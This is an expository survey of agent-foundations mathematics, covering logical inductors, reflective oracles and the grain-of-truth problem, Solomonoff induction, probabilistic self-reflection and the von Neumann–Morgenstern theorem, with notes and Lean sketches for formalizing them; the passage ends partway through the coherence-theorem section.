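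The more interesting UDT 1.0 theorem is easy to formalize incorrectly in Lean. Ordinary probability theory treats the results of all calculations as certain, so an agent that knows its decision rule would be certain of its action and give every alternative probability zero. Mathlib's convention sets expected utility conditional on a probability-zero event to zero. If utilities are positive, whichever action the agent is certain it will take then has the highest expected utility. A faithful version needs an agent that is uncertain what its own calculation will return.

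The budget question arises when proof searches are limited to a fixed number of symbols, as in DupocBot. To approve a successor that searches proofs of up to $n$ symbols, an agent with budget $k$ needs, roughly, a proof of at most $k$ symbols that no contradiction has a proof of $n$ symbols or fewer. If the shortest such proof has about $n$ symbols, the successor's budget can be a fixed fraction of $k$, but if it has about $n^2$, the successor's budget can be only about $\sqrt{k}$. For the proof system S, the length of this proof depends on the same unknown bounds as the nine undecided program games.

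Trust is harder to define. Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given a particular set of possible modifications. This definition is exact once someone specifies the agents and the modifications, but it depends on the first agent's preferences, so an agent with terrible goals trusts a successor that shares them. *Abram Demski*, a mentor profile from the research training program MATS, describes a version of the problem with two logical inductors, which are reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical claims before they can prove them. One represents human scientific and philosophical progress, the other represents AI progress, and the question is when one should trust the other. Logical inductors have beliefs but no preferences, so someone must first define what it would mean for one to trust another.

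## Logical inductors

FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates, but doesn't estimate how likely cooperation is. Levine points out that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need to estimate what the program will do before any proof is available. A logical inductor is an algorithm that makes such estimates. Each day it assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, and it revises these probabilities as proofs arrive and it gets more time to compute.

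### Probabilities for mathematical claims

Arbital's *Logical Induction (incomplete)* uses the number 67,867,967 as an example. About one in 18 numbers of this size is prime. This one is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the chance that it is prime to about 21%. That is a sensible estimate, even though the number is either prime or not and more arithmetic would show which.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about whether a particular number is prime. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. A true mathematical statement follows from anything, including $1+1=2$, so if the number is prime, the claim that it is prime must be as probable as $1+1=2$. Every theorem would therefore need probability 1 even before anyone had proved it.

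A crude algorithm avoids this by giving every sentence probability 0 until a proof appears and 1 afterwards. It is eventually right about every theorem, but its probabilities are useless until then. It is harder to assign reasonable probabilities well before the proofs appear. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as prices in a market and requires that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited money from them.

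### The criterion

The definition has four ingredients:

- A deductive process is a program that outputs a finite set of sentences $D_n$ on each day $n$, and each set contains the one before. In the standard example, $D_n$ is the set of theorems with a PA proof of at most $n$ characters.
- A market is a computable sequence of price lists. $P_n(\varphi)$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. It is the price on day $n$ of a share that pays 1 if $\varphi$ is true, and it doubles as the probability of $\varphi$.
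- A trader has a strategy for each day, which specifies how many shares of finitely many sentences to buy or sell. These amounts are continuous functions of the prices up to and including that day. The trader is polynomial-time if a program can write down the strategy for day $n$ in a number of steps that is at most polynomial in $n$.
- A world labels every sentence true or false. It is plausible on day $n$ if it makes everything in $D_n$ true and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". It may still contradict theorems that have not yet appeared.

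If the trader buys $T_i(\varphi)$ shares of $\varphi$ on day $i$ (a negative number for a sale), its net worth on day $n$ in a world $W$ is

$$V_n(W)=\sum_{i\le n}\sum_{\varphi}T_i(\varphi)\,\bigl(W(\varphi)-P_i(\varphi)\bigr),$$

where $W(\varphi)$ is 1 if $\varphi$ is true in $W$ and 0 otherwise. Collect these values for every day and every world plausible on that day. The trader exploits the market if the collection has a lower bound but no upper bound, so that a limited risk brings unlimited gains. The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. A market that meets it is a logical inductor.

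Suppose a market prices both $\varphi$ and its negation at 0.40 every day. Each day, a trader buys one share of each, for 0.80 in total. Exactly one of the two shares pays 1 in any plausible world, so the trader gains 0.20 a day at no risk. This strategy doesn't require determining which sentence is true, and the gain counts even if PA never decides $\varphi$.

The rule "buy one share of each whenever the two prices add up to less than 1" is not allowed because it is discontinuous, with the order jumping from one share of each to none when the sum reaches 1. A continuous version buys $\max(0,\,1-p-q)$ shares of each at prices $p$ and $q$. At 0.40 each, it buys 0.2 shares of both and gains 0.04 a day, so its total gain still grows without limit.

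Requiring trades to vary continuously with prices prevents traders from exploiting the market through self-referential sentences. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day $n$ is below 0.50. A trader that bought the sentence below 0.50 and sold it otherwise would profit at every price. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must make no trade at some price in between. In a logical inductor, the prices of such sentences tend to 0.50 as $n$ grows.

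### How the algorithm works

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm simulates an economy of traders, each starting with a budget.

Before each trade, a program calculates how much the trader could lose in each plausible world. The trades involve only finitely many sentences, so the program has finitely many cases to check. Suppose the budget is 5, the trader is already down 3 in some world, and the new trade could lose another 4 there. The program halves the trade so that the total loss cannot exceed 5. The program leaves a trader's trades unchanged if its losses would never have reached the budget.

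The algorithm then combines all polynomial-time traders into one "trading firm". To list them, it pairs every program with every polynomial and cuts the program off when its time runs out. Trader number $k$ with budget $b$ gets weight $2^{-k-b}$, and only the first $n$ traders take part on day $n$. The firm can lose at most

$$\sum_{k\ge1}\sum_{b\ge1} b\,2^{-k-b}=2 .$$

If any trader exploits the market, the firm does too, because it receives a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains while all the others together lose at most 2.

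The remaining step is to find prices that the firm cannot exploit. The proof uses a map that raises each price by the number of shares the firm would buy at the current prices, lowers it by the number the firm would sell, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. The map is continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only sentences that cost 1 and sells only sentences that cost 0, so it cannot gain in any world. For example, if the firm orders $0.6-p$ shares of a sentence at price $p$, the unchanged price is 0.60, and the firm buys nothing. If it orders one share whatever the price, the unchanged price is 1.

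Brouwer's theorem proves that suitable prices exist but does not give them. A brute-force search through fractions finds prices at which the firm gains at most $2^{-n}$ on day $n$. The firm's total gains therefore stay below 1, so it does not exploit the market, and neither does any polynomial-time trader.

### Five properties and why they hold

The price of every sentence converges to a limit. Suppose instead that the price of $\varphi$ kept falling below 0.40 and rising above 0.60. A trader programmed with these two numbers could buy a share below 0.40 and sell it above 0.60 each time, without predicting when the next swing will come. The trader gains at least 0.20 per cycle and never holds more than one share, so its risk stays bounded.

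The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability. If a theorem's price settled at 0.90, a trader could wait for the theorem to appear in $D_n$ and then gain about 0.10 on every share. Similarly, if PA proved that $\varphi$ and $\psi$ cannot both be true, and their prices settled at 0.30 each while "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" settled at 0.70, a trader could buy the two separate shares for 0.60 and sell the combined one for 0.70. The payouts would cancel, leaving a gain of 0.10.

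The prices of sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes have limits strictly between 0 and 1. If the price of one of them tended to 0, a trader could buy a share at $1/2$ or less, another at $1/4$ or less, and so on. It would spend at most 1 in total and accumulate an unbounded number of shares, all of which pay out in any plausible world where the sentence is true.

A logical inductor can also assign high probability to theorems that follow a pattern long before they are proved. Let $\varphi_1,\varphi_2,\dots$ be theorems that a program can write down in polynomial time, however long their proofs are. Then $P_n(\varphi_n)$ tends to 1. For instance, suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA cannot prove this for all inputs at once. Let $\varphi_n$ be the statement that its output on input $n$ is one of these three numbers. Running the program on input $n$ might take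 far longer than $n$ days, yet for large $n$ the inductor assigns $\varphi_n$ a probability close to 1 by day $n$.

To see why, consider a trader that buys a share of $\varphi_n$ when its price is below 0.90, waits for the proof, and then looks for the next sentence priced that low. It risks at most 0.90 at a time and gains at least 0.10 from each purchase, so it would exploit the market if it could always find another such sentence. Similar reasoning applies to sentences with no usable pattern. If no efficient method predicts the digits of $\pi$, the price of "the $n$th digit of $\pi$ is a 7" tends to 0.10.

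Finally, a logical inductor trusts its later beliefs. Roughly,

$$P_{\text{now}}\bigl(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi)>p\bigr)\gtrsim p .$$

Suppose $p=0.80$ and today's market gives a 50% chance that the later price of $\varphi$ will exceed 0.80. A contract that pays 1 if that happens and $\varphi$ is true costs 0.30 today, so the conditional probability of $\varphi$ given a later price above 0.80 is only $0.30/0.50=0.60$. A trader buys the contract for 0.30 and sells, for 0.40, a promise to pay 0.80 if the later price exceeds 0.80, which leaves it with 0.10. If the later price is 0.80 or below, neither the contract nor the promise pays anything. If the price is higher, the contract is equivalent to a share of $\varphi$, so the trader sells a share for more than 0.80 and pays the promised 0.80. The trader keeps at least 0.10 in both cases.

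The actual theorem replaces the sharp threshold with one that switches on gradually, because the sharp version is false. One counterexample is the sentence "my later price will be below 0.50", which is certainly false if that price turns out to be 0.50 or more. This trust is also weaker than the kind the Löbian obstacle rules out for agents that act on proofs, because it is approximate, holds only in the long run, and concerns beliefs rather than decisions.

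### Limits on computable probabilities

For each number $n$, PA can prove that none of the first $n$ candidate proofs is a valid proof of a contradiction, so each of these claims has a limiting price of 1. But PA cannot prove the general claim that it is consistent, so the limiting price of that claim is below 1. This violates Gaifman's condition, which requires the probability of "every number has this property" to equal the limit of the probabilities that the first $n$ numbers have it. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method with coherent limiting beliefs can become certain of every general truth in this way.

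Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, study probabilities that satisfy Gaifman's condition and give probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. They prove that no formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, so no program can compute them. A formula that defined them would also define arithmetical truth, since a sentence would be true exactly when its probability was 1. Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do this. Mercier and colleagues then base the probabilities on provability instead of truth, which makes them definable in arithmetic but still not computable.

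The limiting prices of a logical inductor are also definable but not computable. A formula can define them as the limits of the daily prices, which are computable. A program that computed the limits to within 0.25 would separate the theorems of PA, which have limit 1, from the sentences PA refutes, which have limit 0, and no program can do that.

*Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) explains how to construct, for any computable trader, a computable market in which every position the trader takes loses money. If the trader holds one share, then bets against one share, then takes no position, the prices run 100, 90, 99, 108.9 and the trader loses 19. Svozil presents this as an exposition of known ideas. Each such market is tailored to one trader, and another trader could profit from it. A logical inductor, by contrast, is a single market that no polynomial-time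 trader can exploit, though many may make limited gains.

### Open questions, from exact to inexact

For any chosen level below 1, such as 0.99, no computable function can give, for every theorem, a day after which the theorem's price stays above that level. With such a function, a program could decide whether any sentence has a proof by searching at the same time for a proof and for a later day on which the price is not above the level. How fast a particular algorithm converges on a particular sequence of theorems, and how much computing time it needs each day, are still open questions. The published algorithm leaves the list of traders and the search for prices unspecified, and these questions become exact once someone fixes both.

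Some finite-time guarantees follow from the construction. The firm gains less than 1 and the other traders lose at most 2, so trader $k$ with budget $b$ can never gain more than $3\cdot2^{k+b}$. For trader 100 with a budget of 1, that is about $7.6\times10^{30}$. Replacing the weight $2^{-k}$ with $1/(k(k+1))$ lowers this bound to 60,600 by the same argument. But these bounds don't limit how many days a trader needs to make its gains, and a trader waiting for a long proof may take a very long time to make its first. Finding good guarantees for a restricted set of sentences with short proofs would be a reasonable task for a prover.

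The choice of traders is also partly open. The construction works for any class of traders that a program can list, including linear-time traders, but a market built to resist fewer traders has fewer of the good properties. Which properties remain for a given class is a precise mathematical question, but which class best represents good reasoning is not a purely mathematical one.

Another question is whether the criterion is too strict. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* shows that prices that never change always fail it, so the limiting prices of a logical inductor are not a logical inductor. The proof builds a series of increasingly specific claims. Each step adds either a detail that PA leaves open or its negation, whichever gives the cheaper claim, so each claim's price is at most half the previous one. A trader can therefore buy a share of every claim for a bounded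 total, and its gains are unlimited in a world where all the claims are true.

Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat have an unpublished result about a weaker criterion that allows constant prices. As Demski recalls, an algorithm that meets the weaker criterion for every possible deductive process also meets the original one. The two criteria would then differ only for algorithms tailored to a particular deductive process. A prover could test this claim once the weaker criterion's definition and the exact assumptions are public.

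The use of logical inductors in decisions is the least precisely defined topic. When a decision depends on one sentence, such as Goldbach's conjecture, a logical inductor has no way to concentrate its effort on that sentence. An agent that compares its options also has to ask what would happen if its program returned an answer that it does not in fact return. The limiting probability of that event is 0, so probabilities conditional on it are undefined in the limit, and nothing guarantees that they are sensible before then. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to asking in 1993 what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false. Mathematicians had a good answer involving elliptic curves, but nobody has defined what a good answer is in general.

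### Stating the criterion in Lean

There seems to be no machine-checked version of logical induction yet. A Lean statement would have this outline:

```lean
def Exploits (T : Trader) (P : Market) (D : DeductiveProcess) : Prop :=
  BddBelow (netWorths T P D) ∧ ¬ BddAbove (netWorths T P D)

def LogicalInductor (P : Market) (D : DeductiveProcess) : Prop :=
  ∀ T : Trader, PolyTime T → ¬ Exploits T P D

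theorem exists_logicalInductor (D : DeductiveProcess) :
    ∃ P : Market, LogicalInductor P D := by
  sorry
```

For every deductive process, there is a computable sequence of price lists that cannot be exploited by any trader whose daily strategies a program can write down in polynomial time. A trader exploits the prices if its net worth, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on each day, has a lower bound but no upper bound. Such a sequence is a logical inductor, so the theorem shows that logical inductors exist.

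`PolyTime` is probably the hardest definition to get right. The day $n$ has to be encoded in unary, as a row of $n$ strokes, because Mathlib measures running time against the length of the input. In binary, the number 1,000,000 has only 20 digits, so a binary encoding would give traders far too little time and make the resulting criterion much weaker.

Strategies are also awkward, because a trader must output a written formula for its trades rather than a Lean function. In the convergence proof, the formula for today's holdings uses yesterday's holdings three times, so it triples in length every day if written out in full. The language for strategies therefore needs a way to name an intermediate result and reuse it.

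The author must also store prices and trades as exact fractions. This matters for computability because, as Svozil shows, if a trader supplies only increasingly accurate approximations of its position, a program may never determine whether the position is positive, negative or zero. Plausible worlds are easier to define, but the author must require them to obey only the rules for "and", "or" and "not". If the author used models of PA instead, every theorem would count as known from the first day.

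A prover could start with a version that avoids most of these difficulties, namely that for any list of traders, there are prices that none of them can exploit. The proof needs budgets, weighted sums and Brouwer's theorem for a cube. Lyu and Li proved Brouwer's theorem for products of simplices, which covers the cube because the interval from 0 to 1 is a simplex with two corners. The proof would not need polynomial time or even computability, which an author could add later.

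## Reflective oracles, probabilistic reflection and the grain of truth

A logical inductor can estimate what another program will do. If that program also estimates what the inductor will do, and acts on its estimate, each forecast depends on the other. Game theorists call this the grain-of-truth problem.

### Players who predict each other

Suppose two players repeat the same game forever. Each starts with probabilities for the strategies the other might use, updates them after every round, and maximizes expected payoff, with later rounds counting for less. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if each player starts by giving positive probability to the other's actual strategy, a condition called a grain of truth, their play comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, neither player could gain more than a small amount by switching strategy.

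The condition is hard to meet because the best response to a set of strategies often lies outside the set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Let strategy $\pi_t$ cooperate until round $t$ or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. If the players consider only these strategies, the best response is always one of them, so the condition holds. It fails once they also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

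Having players consider every computable strategy doesn't work either. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains that for any computable predictor of bits, a program can calculate the predictor's forecast at each step and output a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most 1/2. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns to predict it. A player who can learn to predict every computable opponent is therefore not computable, so a similar player who considers only computable opponents would leave that player out.

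### An oracle that can answer at random

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid this by giving all players access to the same oracle, a black box that programs can query while they run. A query consists of a program $T$, an input $x$ and a fraction $p$, and the answer is 1 or 0. $T$ may toss coins and query the oracle too. Let $\lambda_T(1 \mid x)$ and $\lambda_T(0 \mid x)$ be the probabilities that $T$ outputs 1 and 0 on input $x$. In the version that Leike and colleagues use, the oracle is reflective if, for every query,

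$$\lambda_T(1 \mid x) > p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the answer is certainly } 1,$$
$$\lambda_T(0 \mid x) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the answer is certainly } 0.$$

In all other cases the oracle may answer at random, with any probabilities. For example, suppose $T$ outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 when $p$ is below 0.3 and 0 when $p$ is above 0.8, but may randomize when $p$ is from 0.3 to 0.8. If $T$ always halts, the oracle may randomize only when $p$ equals the probability that $T$ outputs 1.

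Now take a program that queries the oracle on whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. Suppose the oracle answers 1 with probability $q$, so the program outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $q$ were below 1/2, the program would output 1 more than half the time, and the oracle would have to answer 1 with certainty, which contradicts $q<1/2$. A $q$ above 1/2 fails in the same way. At $q=1/2$, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle is then allowed to randomize its answer. Every reflective oracle therefore answers this query with 1 or 0 with equal probability.

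The same mechanism produces Nash equilibria. In matching pennies, player 1 wins a point if the two coins match, and player 2 wins a point if they differ. Each player queries the oracle, with $p = 1/2$, about a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\bigl(U(\text{heads}) - U(\text{tails}) + 1\bigr),$$

where $U$ is the player's expected payoff, and plays heads if the answer is 1. Let $t$ be the probability that player 2 plays heads. If $t$ were above 1/2, player 1 would always play heads, so player 2 would always play tails, and $t$ would be 0. If $t$ were below 1/2, the same reasoning would make it 1. So $t=1/2$, and player 1 must also play heads half the time, because otherwise player 2's move would be certain.

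Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players of this kind are in a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on their queries. Any equilibrium can arise from a suitable oracle, so when a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the players reach.

### Why such an oracle exists

The existence proof starts with a table that lists the oracle's probability of answering 1 to each query and each program's probability of outputting 1. A map sends each table to the set of its acceptable revisions. If a program's listed probability is above the query's $p$, the revised answer must be 1, and if it is below $p$, the answer must be 0. If it equals $p$, any answer probability is allowed. A table that is one of its own acceptable revisions gives a reflective oracle. Because the table has infinitely many entries and the map sends each table to a set, Fallenstein and colleagues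 use the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The theorem proves that such a table exists but gives no way to find it.

Nash's theorem is enough to prove that a reflective oracle exists for a finite set of queries. For $n$ queries whose programs consult the oracle only about one another, at most $B$ times each, Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game with $n(2B+1)$ players, each with two moves, in which every equilibrium contains a reflective oracle. The oracle's answers are the probabilities with which $n$ of the players choose a particular one of their two moves. The other players supply independent copies of these answers and keep the copies accurate. Ten queries with up to three calls each would need 70 players.

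This lets a prover avoid the infinite-dimensional theorem, because Lyu and Li have already proved Nash's theorem in Lean. Each program is stopped after $k$ steps, or when it asks about anything beyond the first $k$ queries, and a stopped program counts as outputting 0. The finite construction gives an oracle $O_k$ for these shortened programs. By compactness, some subsequence of the $O_k$ converges to an oracle $O$. If a program outputs 1 with probability above $p$ under $O$, it does so within some fixed number of steps, and that probability depends continuously on finitely many answers. So the probability is also above $p$ under $O_k$ for all large $k$ in the subsequence. Those oracles therefore answer 1, and so does $O$. The argument for 0 is the same.

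Leike and colleagues also showed that a reflective oracle can be limit-computable, meaning a program can produce guesses that converge to it. At level $k$, the program guesses the answers to the first $k$ queries as multiples of $2^{-k}$. It then runs the programs in those queries for $k$ steps and backtracks if the guesses violate the definition of a reflective oracle. The program changes its guesses at each level only finitely many times, but nobody can tell which change is the last.

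A reflective oracle does not solve the halting problem. If a program runs a calculation and outputs 1 only once the calculation finishes, the oracle may answer 1 even if the calculation never finishes and the program has no output.

### Players that learn

The strategies that a program can compute with access to a fixed reflective oracle include every computable strategy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proves that this set of strategies solves the grain-of-truth problem. The set contains a mixture that gives every strategy in it positive weight, which a player can use as its beliefs about an opponent, and it contains a best response to those beliefs. To find a best response, the player asks the oracle which action is better, and the oracle can give either answer only when the actions are tied.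 Calculating payoffs to high precision would not be enough, because no finite precision reveals an exact tie.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies to every computable repeated game whose payoffs the players know. According to Wyeth and colleagues, the 2016 paper suggested this result but didn't correctly formulate or prove it in full. It also claimed that each player must know that the others are Bayesian, which is unnecessary.

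The main 2016 theorem covers games that the players don't know in advance, where Bayesian players can fail to learn. In one example of matching pennies, player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails and player 2 always plays heads, so player 1 wins 2/3 of the rounds and player 2 wins 1/3. Either could do better by exploiting the other's pattern, but neither tries because each strongly believed from the start that deviating from its own pattern would make its payoff zero forever.

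Leike and colleagues solve this with Thompson sampling, in which a player samples an environment from its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then samples again. This makes players explore enough that, for any $\varepsilon>0$, the probability that each is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response tends to 1. The multi-agent proofs are not in the paper but in Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), so a prover would need the thesis too.

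Earlier impossibility theorems seemed to rule out such results. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved one for games in which a tiny random amount is added to every payoff. Exact ties then have probability zero, so rational players never randomize, and in matching pennies they cannot both predict each other. The theorem does not apply to the games Wyeth and colleagues study, because their set of games is countable, which excludes arbitrary real perturbations. The oracle's answers about programs that may not halt are also flexible enough to make two payoffs exactly equal. These results require the players to share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call that assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

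### Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle

Solomonoff induction is an idealized predictor that mixes all the hypotheses a program can generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under such a mixture. The ordinary mixture isn't computable, though it is built from programs. With a reflective oracle, the mixture of all hypotheses computable with the oracle is itself one of them. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) derives several results from this.

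One concerns incomplete models, which restrict some features of the data and leave the rest open. An example is the rule that every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it. The odd-numbered bits can come from any source, even an uncomputable one. To show that the mixture $\xi$ learns the rule, Kusum constructs a hypothesis that follows the rule on even bits and copies $\xi$ on odd bits. This hypothesis is computable from $\xi$, so it belongs to the class, and $\xi$ gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability the hypothesis gives it. Both make the same predictions on odd bits, so those predictions cancel, which bounds $\xi$'s total loss on the even bits.

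More generally, a model can specify an interval for the probability that the next bit is 1. Let $d_t$ be the distance from $\xi$'s prediction at step $t$ to the interval. For any process that respects the intervals,

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t d_t^2\right] \le (K+C)\ln 2,$$

where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the intervals and $C$ is a constant. If $K+C$ is 100, the expected number of predictions that miss by more than 0.1 is at most $69.3/0.02$, or about 3,470.

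Ordinary Solomonoff induction has a much weaker known guarantee. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) prove that its squared errors on bits fixed by a computable pattern also have a finite sum, but their bound grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's program. They don't know whether a polynomial bound holds. For repeated bits, the sum of the unsquared errors can be infinite.

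Kusum also constructs a predictor from which one can compute every hypothesis in its class. It stores the hypotheses' probabilities in its forecasts after the strings 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on. Each string is assigned to one hypothesis and one history. If the hypothesis gives probability $r$ to a 1 after that history, the new predictor gives probability $(1+r)/3$ to a 1 after the assigned string. For example, it stores 0.6 as 0.533, and multiplying by 3 and subtracting 1 recovers the original value. No sequence begins with more than one of these strings, so the change affects at most one prediction along any sequence, and the probability of any string falls by at most a factor of 3. It is open whether every hypothesis can also be computed from the original mixture $\xi$.

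Wyeth and colleagues apply reflective oracles to Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. Earlier convergence results assumed that the agent's strategy belongs to the class it uses to predict itself, but gave no example of such a class. Reflective oracles provide one. The results also depend on another technical condition, which nobody has verified for any class.

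### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

A similar fixed point exists for theories. Tarski's theorem stops a theory from defining its own truth, since some sentence would then be true exactly when it is not true. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents a result by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, who give the theory a symbol $P$ for its own probabilities instead. Write $\mathbb{P}$ for the probabilities that its sentences actually have. The reflection principle is that, for every sentence $\varphi$ and all fractions $a$ and $b$,

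$$a<\mathbb{P}(\varphi)<b \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{P}\bigl(a<P(\varphi)<b\bigr)=1 .$$

This avoids a contradiction even for a sentence $\lambda$ equivalent to $P(\lambda)<1$. If $\mathbb{P}(\lambda)$ were 0.7, the principle would give probability 1 to $P(\lambda)<0.8$. That implies $\lambda$, so $\mathbb{P}(\lambda)$ would have to be 1. The same argument excludes every value below 1, so $\mathbb{P}(\lambda)=1$. The theory therefore gives probability 1 to $P(\lambda)<1$, which is false, but also to $P(\lambda)>0.99$, $P(\lambda)>0.999$ and so on. Its error about its own probability is smaller than any positive fraction. This is consistent because the single claim that $P(\lambda)$ exceeds every fraction below 1 need not have probability 1.

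Exact self-knowledge would be inconsistent. If $\mathbb{P}(\lambda)=1$ implied that the sentence $P(\lambda)=1$ has probability 1, then $\lambda$ and its negation would both have probability 1. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) derives a similar contradiction from a small set of axioms. *How to express self-referential probability* instead assigns some self-referential sentences only a range of probabilities.

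The existence proof for $\mathbb{P}$ uses a map that sends each coherent assignment of probabilities to the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to its true interval statements. Kakutani's theorem gives a fixed point, provided that the map has a closed graph. The strict inequalities ensure this, because if a sequence of probabilities converges to a value strictly between $a$ and $b$, its terms eventually all lie there too. The proof is non-constructive, and no program could compute such an assignment, for the same reason that none can compute the limiting prices of a logical inductor. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* objected that the proof also doesn't show that $\mathbb{P}$ is definable in the theory's language. The symbol $P$ is an addition to the language, and the principle only restricts the probabilities assigned to statements about it.

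### What a prover could start on

The definition of a reflective oracle is short once someone has defined `Machine`, for programs that toss coins and query an oracle, and `outputProb`, for their output probabilities:

```lean
def Reflective (O : Machine → List Bool → ℚ → unitInterval) : Prop :=
  ∀ (T : Machine) (x : List Bool) (p : ℚ),
    (p < outputProb O T x true → O T x p = 1) ∧
    (1 - p < outputProb O T x false → O T x p = 0)
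```

Here `unitInterval` is Mathlib's type of numbers from 0 to 1, and `O T x p` is the probability of the answer 1. If `<` were replaced with `≤`, no oracle would be reflective, and every theorem that begins "for every reflective oracle" would be vacuously true. This is because the program that does the opposite of the oracle's answer outputs each bit half the time, so the oracle would have to answer both 1 and 0 with certainty.

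| Target | Status | What a Lean version needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective oracle for finitely many queries | Paper theorem | Nash's theorem and programs with a limited number of queries |
| Reflective oracle for all queries | Paper theorem | `Machine`, `outputProb` and a compactness argument |
| Limit-computable reflective oracle | Paper theorem | The backtracking search as a program |
| Convergence in known repeated games | Paper theorem | Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, mixtures and best responses |
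| Convergence in unknown games | Paper theorem | Convergence results for Thompson sampling |
| Learning from incomplete models | Paper theorem | Program length and inequalities for KL divergence |
| Probabilistic reflection | Paper theorem | Coherent probabilities on sentences and Kakutani's theorem in infinite dimensions |
| Does some mixture-like predictor in the class fail to determine the whole class? | Exact open problem | Computability from a predictor's forecasts |
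| Is there a polynomial error bound for ordinary Solomonoff induction on patterns? | Exact open problem | Program length and the universal mixture, but no oracle |
| Which probability measures are computable with every reflective oracle? | Exact open problem | Computability of measures relative to an oracle |
| How special are reflective oracles among solutions to the grain-of-truth problem? | Definition-dependent | A way to compare solutions |

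Wyeth and colleagues ask whether any measures besides the computable ones are computable with every reflective oracle. Any measure is computable with some reflective oracle, because the oracle's free answers about programs that never halt can encode anything. But the answer for every oracle is probably no. A program can eventually detect any violation of the definition of a reflective oracle, and a 1972 theorem by Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare shows that a set defined in this way has a member that doesn't help to compute a given uncomputable object. A prover would have to extend that theorem from oracles with fixed answers to oracles with random ones.

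## Coherence theorems and money pumps

Players that use a reflective oracle maximize expected payoff because their designers built them to. Coherence arguments try to show that any capable agent would do the same, since otherwise a trader could lead it through a series of choices that leaves it worse off. These arguments combine theorems, some of which have been checked by computer, with assumptions about how agents choose.

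### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A lottery assigns probabilities to a finite set of outcomes. Write $p \succsim q$ if an agent likes lottery $p$ at least as much as $q$. If $q \succsim p$ also holds, the agent is indifferent, and if it doesn't, the agent strictly prefers $p$, written $p \succ q$. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem uses four axioms:

- Completeness: for all $p$ and $q$, $p \succsim q$ or $q \succsim p$.
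- Transitivity: if $p \succsim q$ and $q \succsim r$, then $p \succsim r$.
- Independence: if $p \succ q$, then $\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r \succ \alpha q + (1-\alpha) r$ for every $r$ and every $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if $p \succ q \succ r$, then some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is strictly better than $q$, and another is strictly worse.

An agent satisfies all four if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that $p \succsim q$ exactly when $\sum_x p(x)u(x) \ge \sum_x q(x)u(x)$.

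Suppose the outcomes are trips to Paris (the best), Rome, and a remote village (the worst). By independence, a gamble between Paris and the village gets strictly better as the chance of Paris rises. Take the lowest chance above which the gamble is strictly better than Rome. At that chance, the gamble can't be strictly better than Rome, because by continuity it would still be better at a slightly lower chance. It can't be strictly worse either, because by continuity it would still be worse at a slightly higher chance. So by completeness, the agent is indifferent between the gamble and Rome.

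If this happens at 0.7, we set $u(\text{Rome}) = 0.7$, with $u = 1$ for Paris and $u = 0$ for the village. By independence, a coin flip between Rome and the village is as good as a 0.35 chance of Paris. In the same way, every lottery is as good as a chance of Paris equal to the lottery's expected utility. The function $u$ is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

### A Lean axiom that allows only indifference

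Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018), in *Towards Formal Foundations for Game Theory*, proved the von Neumann-Morgenstern utility theorem for finite sets of outcomes in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, in almost 2,400 lines. They introduced each axiom only where a proof needed it and found that many intermediate results don't need all the axioms. Their library entry, *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, covers both directions of the "if and only if".

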